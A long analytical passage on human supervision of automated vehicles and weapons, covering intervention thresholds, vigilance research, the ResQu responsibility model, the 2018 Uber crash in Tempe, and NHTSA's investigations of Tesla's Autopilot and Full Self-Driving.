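Whether an operator should step in depends on what a mistake in either direction would cost. Suppose that a needless intervention costs C, and that stepping in when there is a real fault averts a harm of H. If the probability of a fault is p, stepping in averts an expected harm of p × H and wastes an expected (1 − p) × C. It is therefore worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H).

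Suppose there is a fault in one observation per 1,000. The operator has an alarm, which could be a buzzer or just her own impression that something looks wrong. It goes off for 90 per cent of faults and for 5 per cent of the observations in which nothing is wrong. In 1,000 observations, she can expect 0.9 correct alarms and 999 × 0.05 = 49.95 false ones. The probability of a fault after an alarm is

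0.9 / (0.9 + 49.95) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 per cent.

If H is 1,000 times C, as it might be when the bus is approaching a child, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. She should then stop the bus at every alarm, even though 98 of every 100 stops will be needless. If H is only 20 times C, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent, and she should let the bus carry on. An alarm of this quality justifies stepping in only if H is more than about 55 times C. Two operators who monitor equally well and see the same thing could therefore be right to make different decisions if the ratio of H to C differs between them.

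The same figures show what monitoring is worth. The table gives the expected loss per 1,000 observations under three policies.

| Policy | If H = 1,000C | If H = 20C |
|---|---|---|
| Never step in | 1,000C | 20C |
| Step in at every alarm | 150C | 52C |
| Always step in | 999C | 999C |

When the stakes are high, acting on the alarm prevents 85 per cent of the loss. An operator who sees nothing can only step in always or never, and both give very bad results. When the stakes are low, an operator who acts on every alarm does worse than the machine alone. In that case, the alarm would be worth acting on only if its false-alarm rate were below about 1.8 per cent. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that the most demanding kind of effective oversight, which they call "synergy", requires the overseer to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone.

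By this reasoning, the Volvo drivers who crashed are hard to defend. Steering round an obstacle on an empty track has almost no downside. Even a driver who was 99 per cent sure that the car would brake should steer if hitting the obstacle would be more than 99 times as bad as a needless swerve. Hitting a stationary car is plausibly that much worse, though hitting a bag of rubbish may not be.

The formula also leaves out timing. A driver who waits another second learns more about whether the car will brake, so waiting can be sensible at first. But as the obstacle gets closer, intervening prevents less harm, and eventually none. A driver can therefore wait too long for more evidence without ever deciding not to intervene.

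### Remedies that worked

Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the vigilance decrement by interrupting his participants with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to pay special attention had no effect. In 1958 Jenkins found that a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced the decrement. People who first practise with frequent signals also detect more signals later, even when these are rare.

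Employers could build on this by staging faults. Airport security companies already insert images of weapons into X-rays of harmless luggage to see whether screeners notice. Staged faults would give the shuttle operator more signals to detect and regular feedback, and they might keep her from assuming that the bus always behaves the same way. A single staged fault is probably not enough. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane for each of the 16 Volvo drivers with written instructions. Six did nothing, and 15 minutes later five of the 16 hit the bag.

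Attention reminders in the Volvo tests helped drivers keep watching. None of the 16 drivers who received reminders looked away for more than eight seconds, while 11 of the 30 drivers without them did. This suggests that the driver monitoring cameras carmakers now install can help, but the crashes show that reminders do not correct a driver's mistaken belief about what the car will do.

A request to take over tells the driver that the car will stop handling the situation, which a reminder does not. Pipkorn and colleagues predicted that a prompt would produce earlier responses, and later test-track experiments at the same university suggest that a request before the same kind of obstacle reduces crashes. The drone experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues cannot show how much a warning sound helps, because every participant heard one. A machine can request a takeover only if it detects the problem,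 and the Volvo needed a supervisor because it was supposed to be unable to detect the bag.

### How much a supervisor contributes

An operator can have an important job and still make little difference to what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish her *role responsibility*, the duties assigned to her, from her *causal responsibility*, her actual influence on outcomes, which they measure using information theory.

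The measure is based on *entropy*, a number for how uncertain an outcome is. For an outcome that happens with probability p, the entropy in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is 1 when the chances are even and 0 when the outcome is certain. The human's causal responsibility is the share of the outcome's entropy that remains once one knows what the automation contributed:

causal responsibility = entropy of the outcome given the automation's contribution / entropy of the outcome.

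Suppose a weapon labels half of the objects it detects as hostile, and attacks only if an operator approves. If she approves attacks on all the objects labelled hostile and no others, anyone who knows the label can predict the outcome. The outcome has no entropy once the label is known, so her causal responsibility is zero, even though the weapon never fires without her approval. Now suppose she has her own view of the area and goes against the label in 10 per cent of cases, refusing to attack objects labelled hostile as often as she approves attacks on other objects. Attacks still happen half the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the label is known, 0.47 bits remain, so her causal responsibility is 47 per cent. If she goes against the label in only 2 per cent of cases, her causal responsibility is 14 per cent.

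If the operator loses her own view and sees only the machine's label and confidence score, any rule she follows makes the outcome depend entirely on the machine's output. For example, she might approve every attack with a score above 0.9. Her causal responsibility is then zero, however carefully she reads the screen, because the manufacturer could have programmed her rule into the weapon. The rule might still save lives, but the measure does not count her contribution in choosing it. She has no way to discover that the machine is wrong in a particular case. Monitoring can provide one only if some of her information comes from a source other than the machine.

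The score measures how much influence an operator has, not how well she uses it. An operator who ignored the label and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to autonomous weapons and find that the human's share of responsibility is often low even when people have major functions. They conclude that policies of keeping "humans in the loop" are misleading. Their figures are averages over many future events, which suits a designer comparing systems. For a single past event, they discuss another measure, which sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's action to decide the outcome. If pressing the button would have stopped the bus, an operator who failed to press it scores 1. If a colleague would also have had to release a lock, the operator scores 1/2.

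The ResQu model assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of how the human and the machine behave. It also leaves out time, so it cannot represent a driver who makes the right decision too late.

### Trained staff in real control rooms

The Volvo study's 28 per cent is a poor estimate of how often supervising drivers would crash on public roads. There was no other traffic, the participants knew they were in a study, and a safety driver sat in the back. Some of those who hit the bag said this was probably not dangerous in a test. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people would.

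Professional operators might do better. In 1981 Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could detect certain signals almost without effort, and found no vigilance decrement for those signals. A shuttle operator could perhaps learn to recognize a particular warning pattern this way, but practice may not make it effortless to judge whether a bus's software has misinterpreted an unfamiliar street.

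There are also reasons to expect professionals to do worse. In the flight simulator, the automation missed between two and seven malfunctions every ten minutes, which participants had to catch, while an operator of a mature system may wait months for one. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could hamper the response to a total failure even if the automation had been more than 99 per cent reliable. The wartime radar observers were trained staff with lives at stake, and the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg had a paid safety driver.

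Employers could learn more about how well an operator detects faults by staging some during ordinary shifts. If she caught 40 of 50 over several months, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her detection rate would be about 67 to 89 per cent. This would be better evidence about her than any experiment on volunteers, provided that she could not tell staged faults from real ones. It would still be weak evidence of how well she detects faults that nobody had thought to stage.

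## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and supervise the car. She could have used the working brakes and steering at any time, but she spent five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down. She had the same job and powers as Nyholm's supervising driver, but she was not paying the attention he assumes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, published its final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

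### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 with sensors and driving software added by Uber. The software assigned each object it detected to a class, such as vehicle or bicycle, and predicted the object's path from its class and earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, as Herzberg did.

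| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Reached 71 km/h (44 mph) | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classed her as a vehicle outside its path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Classed her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Still looking down |
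| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as unknown and partly in its lane, and planned to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle directly in its path, recognized an emergency and suppressed braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Continued to suppress braking | Looked up at the road |
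| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer left |
| 0 | Hit Herzberg at 63 km/h (39 mph) | Braked 0.7 seconds later |

Uber had built in the delay that began 1.2 seconds before impact. If avoiding a collision required very hard or abrupt braking, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for hazards that did not exist. The operator got no signal that this second had begun. When it ended, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to lessen the impact.

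The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The car was coming out of a bend when its radar first detected her, so even a careful driver might have missed her then. By 3.9 seconds before impact the road ahead was straight and lit, and she was entering the lane next to the car's.

This estimate may be too cautious, because it seems to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car would have needed to stop. A braking car covers less ground in that time than one at constant speed. Full braking from 71 km/h would have stopped the car in about 21 metres, which it would otherwise have covered in 1.1 seconds. Ignoring the delay before the brakes take effect, a driver could have avoided the impact by braking as late as 1.1 seconds before it. Vasquez looked up at about that point, which left no time to react.

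A driver who was watching the road would therefore have had enough time to react, but she might not have done so. Like many of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo test-track experiments, she might have kept her eyes on the road but expected the car to brake.

### What Uber asked of the operator

Uber's procedures required the operator to monitor the road and the driving system, and to take over in an emergency. She had to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. She also had to report unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. She could take back control at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob.

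Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, in which operators practised on a closed course with motorized pedestrian dummies. She had since supervised the car on this route 73 times. The NTSB found no sign of fatigue and ruled out inexperience and ignorance of the system as factors.

The operator looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction. Her phone was out of the in-car camera's view, but records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the drive.

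The programme started at 9.16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. The vigilance decrement cannot explain why she started it, since she had hardly begun monitoring the car. Her 73 earlier trips are a more likely influence, because she may have learned from them that she rarely needed to intervene.

### The monitors Uber removed

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made note-taking simpler and that using one operator per car let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported in November 2019 that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators per car.

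A second person would have had no brake pedal but could have shouted a warning. The NTSB says a second person could help detect hazards and also remind the driver of her responsibilities. A driver is less likely to watch television at the wheel with a colleague in the next seat. Removing the colleague also gave the driver a reason to look away from the road, since she now had to use the tablet herself.

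Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. Even with no action from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving about 1.4 seconds to begin full braking.

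Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The factory system was probably better at monitoring for this hazard than the experimental one that replaced it.

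### Monitoring the monitor

Monitoring a car means finding out whether it is driving properly, which is different from monitoring whether its operator is watching it. A supervisor can monitor the operator from an office, without seeing the road.

Uber had equipment for both kinds of monitoring. It regularly reviewed recordings from the eleven cameras the car used to perceive its surroundings, as part of developing the software. Another camera pointed at the operator, but managers rarely looked at its recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Those checks still identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in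 the last quarter of 2017.

Regular video checks would have taken little time. The Tempe centre employed 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators per supervisor. Reviewing ten minutes of video per operator each week would have taken each supervisor less than three hours. Ten minutes of footage like the end of this drive would have been enough to expose the problem. Checks might have missed Vasquez if she had never done this before, but operators who expect checks may behave better even if they are never caught.

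Reviewing past crashes could not have replaced either kind of monitoring. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Someone who read only those records would have had little reason to worry about pedestrians. But operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, which the software did not allow for.

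After the crash, Uber returned to using two operators in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The system monitored the operator both in real time and over time, but it measured only where the operator looked. It would not have alerted the drivers in the Volvo experiments who watched the obstacle and still hit it.

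Someone also has to make sure that supervisors do their checks. This doesn't have to create an endless chain of supervisors, because each level can work more slowly than the one below it. The car may need correcting within two seconds, while a weekly look at an operator's videos and an occasional audit of her supervisor could be enough. Uber's test division had no separate safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager and lacked experience in safety management.

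Arizona's rules did little to ensure that anyone monitored test cars. The state's 2015 order on self-driving cars required only that someone, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary. In effect, that person had to be able to intervene but did not have to monitor the car. A new order, which took effect shortly before the crash, added no special safety requirements for test cars with a person inside. California, by contrast, required test operators either to control the car physically or to monitor it actively.

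### Probable cause and prosecution

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and to monitor the driving system, because her phone distracted her. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against their complacency. It attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

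The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasized the company's role more. He described the inappropriate actions of both the operator and the driving system as symptoms of its ineffective safety culture, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts the agency's own analysis, which stresses how badly people supervise automation. The NTSB does call Vasquez's distraction both deliberate and a typical effect of automation complacency, but conduct can be both. Drink-driving is a choice, yet the owner of a bar with a large car park can predict that some customers will do it. If the agency made a mistake, it was to present the operator's failure as the cause and the company's failures as only contributing, since its evidence doesn't obviously justify that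 ranking.

In March 2019, Fortune reported that a county attorney had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Road safety advocates criticized the prosecutors for pursuing only the person behind the wheel, according to Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020).

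Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) left the offence "undesignated", so the court could later class it as a felony or a misdemeanour. She waived a trial, so no jury weighed her share of responsibility against her employer's.

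### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly attribute responsibility for an action to a human who had limited control over an automated system. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a *moral* crumple zone protects the technological system by putting the blame on the nearest human operator. Elish posted a preprint in April 2016, almost two years before Herzberg's death, so she did not devise the idea to fit this crash.

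Part of the description does not fit Vasquez. She had a great deal of control over the car, since touching the brake would have overridden the software. She knew that the company prohibited phone use, and she drove past a poster warning against it as she left the garage that night, according to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*. She also chose to stream a television programme. Blaming her would have been much harder to defend if she had been watching the road and the car had given her too little time to brake.

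But the operator had almost no control over the test programme. Other people decided to remove her colleague, switch off the Volvo's emergency braking and suppress the self-driving system's braking without warning her. They also ran the car at 72 km/h with software that made no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber knew from its own checks that operators used their phones. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber later acknowledged underestimating how difficult the operators' task would be.

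The two kinds of control matter for different questions. On this trip, a more conscientious operator would probably have saved Herzberg. But Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times. Suppose that one trip in 1,000 needed a rescue and that operators missed one rescue in 20 (both figures are invented). Over 50,000 trips, the company could expect operators to be needed 50 times and to fail two or three times. Replacing one careless operator out of 254 would hardly have changed the expected number of failures, while restoring the Volvo's automatic braking or the second operator might have reduced it a lot.

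The facts support blaming Vasquez for failing to watch, and blaming Uber for a programme in which such a failure was likely to kill somebody. The idea of a moral crumple zone fits the outcome in the criminal courts, where only Vasquez was held responsible. It fits the investigation less well, because the NTSB directed most of its criticism at Uber. The county attorney's decision not to charge Uber does not show that the company deserved no blame, since a company can be morally at fault without being criminally liable.

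### Which version of the thesis the crash supports

The crash is strong evidence that giving an authorised person a working control is not enough, a point common to all three versions. Better brakes or a larger knob would have made no difference while Vasquez was looking down.

The crash is less helpful for choosing between the strong version, which requires a human to monitor in real time, and the weak version, which requires only a reliable monitor of some kind. Both are equally good explanations of the failure. Uber had designed the car to depend on a human in exactly this kind of emergency, and an attentive person would probably have prevented the death. But the experimental software also kept misclassifying Herzberg, and the Volvo's factory automatic braking, which was off, would probably have prevented the death with nobody watching. The crash therefore cannot show that a human monitor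 was necessary.

Uber arguably satisfied the moderate version, since it had given a person the duty to monitor and judge, and its engineers regularly reviewed the car's recordings. The moderate version states only a necessary condition, so this case is not a counterexample. But it suggests that when a car may need correcting within two seconds, assigning the duty achieves little unless someone also checks that the person is monitoring.

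A single crash also cannot show how often human monitoring works. Investigators studied this drive because it ended in a death, and did not study earlier drives on which an operator may have braked in time to avoid hitting someone. Uber's tablet let operators mark a takeover as "critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous. Comparing those takeovers with the hazards that operators missed would give a much better estimate of how often monitoring works.

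## Tesla's driver assistance and its customers as monitors

Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez to watch its test car, trained her for three weeks and filmed her at work. Tesla asks its customers to do much the same work unpaid, with no supervisor to review video of them. Instead, the car checks whether its driver is paying attention.

### How Tesla divides the driving

According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), *Autopilot* is the simultaneous use of Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, or FSD, uses cameras to detect traffic signals, vehicles and pedestrians, and plans a path through ordinary streets. Both are Level 2 systems, so the person at the wheel is still the driver.

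Tesla described the driver's job in a recall report it filed with NHTSA in December 2023. A driver using Autosteer must keep her hands on the wheel at all times, stay attentive to the road, and steer, brake or accelerate "as needed". Keeping her hands on the wheel prepares her to intervene, but it is not monitoring. "As needed" means that she must judge when to intervene.

That judgement can be harder than driving. Suppose FSD is approaching a red light at 50 km/h. A comfortable stop, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 32 metres, and an emergency stop, at 8, takes about 12. If the car gives no other sign, the driver cannot tell that it has missed the light until it passes the 32-metre point without slowing. She then has 20 metres, or about 1.4 seconds, to notice, decide and brake. She could brake earlier, but if she did so at every light, she would be doing the driving herself.

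### What the attention checks can show

Tesla's older check measures torque, the turning force the driver's hands put on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects too little, the car displays a message, then sounds an alarm, and eventually disables the feature for the rest of the drive. In 2021 Tesla also began using the cabin camera, in cars that have one, to check whether the driver is looking at the road. Since 2024 some FSD drivers have been able to meet the attention requirement mainly by watching the road.

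| Signal | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Torque on the wheel | Something is pulling slightly on the wheel | Where the driver is looking; a hand that rests on the wheel without pulling |
| Cabin camera | Her head and eyes point towards the road | Whether she has understood what she sees or expects the car to deal with it |
| Response to a warning | She is awake and able to react | What she was doing before the warning |
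| Repeated warnings | She often fails the check | Poor monitoring by someone who has learned to pass it |

Hands on the wheel were a weak sign that a driver was ready to act. In 2022 NHTSA described 11 crashes in which the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds before the crash. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the crash, and four gave none at all, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*.

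The sensor also triggers warnings when drivers are already holding the wheel. In a study published in 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, 14 people used Autopilot for a month. They triggered nearly 4,000 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles, and for roughly half of them they had at least one hand on the wheel. They usually nudged the wheel quickly, before the warning could escalate. A driver who gets a warning every three miles or so, often while holding the wheel, may learn to treat it as a chore that has little to do with danger.

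In March 2024 IIHS also rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems and gave 11 of them, including Autopilot and FSD, its lowest rating, "poor". The Tesla software it tested predated the recall. The ratings compare features, such as whether a car monitors both the driver's eyes and hands, and do not measure how many crashes better safeguards would prevent.

None of these signals measures a driver's judgement. The Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle and still hit it would have passed a camera check. A company could learn more by comparing the moments when drivers took over with what the car would otherwise have done, which would show whether drivers tend to intervene too late.

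### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving emergency vehicles stopped on the road. It later reviewed 956 crashes that allegedly involved Autopilot. It set aside 489 because another driver was at fault, the data were insufficient, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the other 467.

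| Type of crash | Number | What the driver could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path | 211 | Seen the hazard and braked or steered |
| The car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | Decided beforehand not to use Autosteer there |
| The driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident, while cruise control stayed on | 111 | Noticed that the car had stopped steering |

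In the low-grip crashes, the car generally left its lane almost at once, so a driver watching the road would have reacted too late to help. The driver's useful decision was whether to switch on Autosteer.

The accidental disengagements show how watching the road differs from monitoring the machine. A driver might nudge the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer and still believe the car is steering. To prevent a crash, the driver has to know that Autosteer is off. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override.

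Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 where it was visible for ten seconds or more. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight. In a larger set of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78 per cent did not steer or steered that late.

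NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving. But a driver who is watching can also respond late because they trust the car too much, as in the Volvo experiments, so these figures cannot show whether the drivers failed in monitoring or in judgement. Neither these figures nor the Uber crash can show how often supervision fails.

These drivers crashed despite meeting Tesla's own criteria for engagement, which is the finding that counts most against the company. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on the driver with a system that would operate in many conditions. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, which can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then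 resumed by themselves. NHTSA also criticized the name "Autopilot" because other makers generally use words like "assist", which suggest the driver is still needed.

### The recall and the inquiry into its remedy

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, though it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. Tesla accepted in its recall report that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts, simpler ways to switch Autosteer on and off, and extra checks when drivers used it off motorways or approached traffic lights and signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to supervise Autosteer would eventually lose the use of it.

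The suspension rule uses a record of the driver's past behaviour to decide whether she may keep supervising the car, so the monitor is herself reviewed over time. Uber's managers had the video to review Vasquez this way but did not use it. The rule works only as well as the attention check, however, and a driver who has learned when to nudge the wheel may never lose access.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024. It said a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. On the same day it opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update, with no reported injuries, and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could readily reverse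 it. Such a safeguard does little for the drivers who need it most if they can switch it off. The inquiry appears to still be open.

### Full Self-Driving and late warnings

NHTSA's more recent investigations mostly concern FSD. Actually Smart Summon, a separate feature, lets an owner move a parked car by phone while supervising it.

| Subject | Cars covered (millions) | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
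| FSD in poor visibility | 3.2 | Opened October 2024; raised to an engineering analysis in March 2026 |
| Late crash reports by Tesla | Not applicable | Opened August 2025; still open in September 2026 |
| Traffic violations by FSD | 2.9 | Opened October 2025; Tesla's answers due in February 2026 |
| Actually Smart Summon | 2.6 | Closed April 2026 after software fixes |

The visibility investigation concerns software that is meant to alert the driver when the cameras' view is impaired. Tesla added it in 2021, when it stopped using radar and began to rely on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact. It had also lost track of the vehicle in front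 or had never detected it. Tesla's analysis indicated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. According to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, NHTSA is looking at six more incidents and has moved to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues imagined a car whose alarm fails to sound because it relies on the same software that missed the hazard. The FSD crashes look like real examples of this. A driver may be able to see a lorry that glare has hidden from the cameras, but the car may not alert her to it, so she can correct the car only if she is already watching.

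The traffic investigation began with 58 incidents in which cars on FSD reportedly ran red lights, crossed into oncoming lanes or broke other traffic laws. According to NHTSA, 44 of these were owners' complaints, and the incidents included 14 crashes that injured 23 people. By December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) cites regulators as saying that many drivers in these accidents reported that the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. A car cannot warn its driver about an error it has not detected, such as misreading a red light as green.

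Complaints cannot show how often FSD runs red lights, because NHTSA does not count the red lights at which it stops. The number of such cases in Tesla's own files was also uncertain. When the company asked for more time in January 2026, it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, most of them presumably irrelevant, according to NHTSA (2026).

The Smart Summon investigation ended with a milder conclusion. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* (2026) reports that most incidents were low-speed collisions with objects such as parked cars and garage doors, often early in a session when the user could not see well. NHTSA knew of no injuries. The users supervising by phone were also poor monitors, but their cars moved at walking pace and mostly damaged property.

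Fatal crashes with Tesla's systems engaged have continued. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) drew attention to how much of the federal records is blacked out. *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (OhMyGeek!, 2026) describes three earlier fatal crashes whose records are also redacted. In two of them, a Model 3 had stopped on a motorway before another vehicle hit it, and in the third, a car was travelling at 104 mph. Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged shortly before the crashes but withheld the narrative and the software version. The public records do not establish whether the drivers were using Autopilot or FSD, or whether the two cars stopped by mistake or because a driver had fallen ill.

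Autopilot can also be engaged in a crash without being at fault. In a fatal crash in Texas, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to the NTSB findings reported in Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* (2026).

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent at fault and McGee responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's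 coverage.

Tesla argued at trial that McGee alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which prevented Autopilot from braking. Curley (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, that Tesla had asked a federal appeals court to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash. The court had not yet ruled. Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury had enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

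The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. If the court will not overturn the whole verdict, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million, and the total award from $243 million to about $172 million.

The jury's percentages divide the compensation, so they have to add up to 100, but shares of moral responsibility don't have to. McGee could be fully to blame for looking away at 62 mph, and Tesla could also be seriously to blame for selling a system that tempted drivers to look away. The punitive damages reflect a judgement about Tesla's conduct that is separate from its share of the loss. Neither figure is much evidence about Tesla's current cars, because the crash happened more than four years before the recall.

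### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla publishes crash rates for its cars with and without Autopilot in use as evidence that the system makes driving safer. It generally counts only crashes in which airbags or similar devices went off. NHTSA points out that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record, and that Tesla may receive no data if the car has no mobile signal or the crash breaks its antenna. The agency found crashes involving Autopilot that were missing from Tesla's data.

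If Tesla misses the same share of crashes with Autopilot on and off, the missing crashes matter less for comparing the two than for comparing Tesla's figures with national statistics based on police reports.

The mix of roads is a more serious problem, since Tesla intends Autosteer mainly for motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. In an invented example, motorways have one crash per 4 million miles and other roads have four, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90 per cent of Autopilot miles are on motorways, Autopilot will have 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per 4 million miles. If 30 per cent of miles driven without Autopilot are on motorways, the rate for those miles will be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1. Autopilot would appear more than twice as safe even though it had no effect on the crash rate on either type of road.

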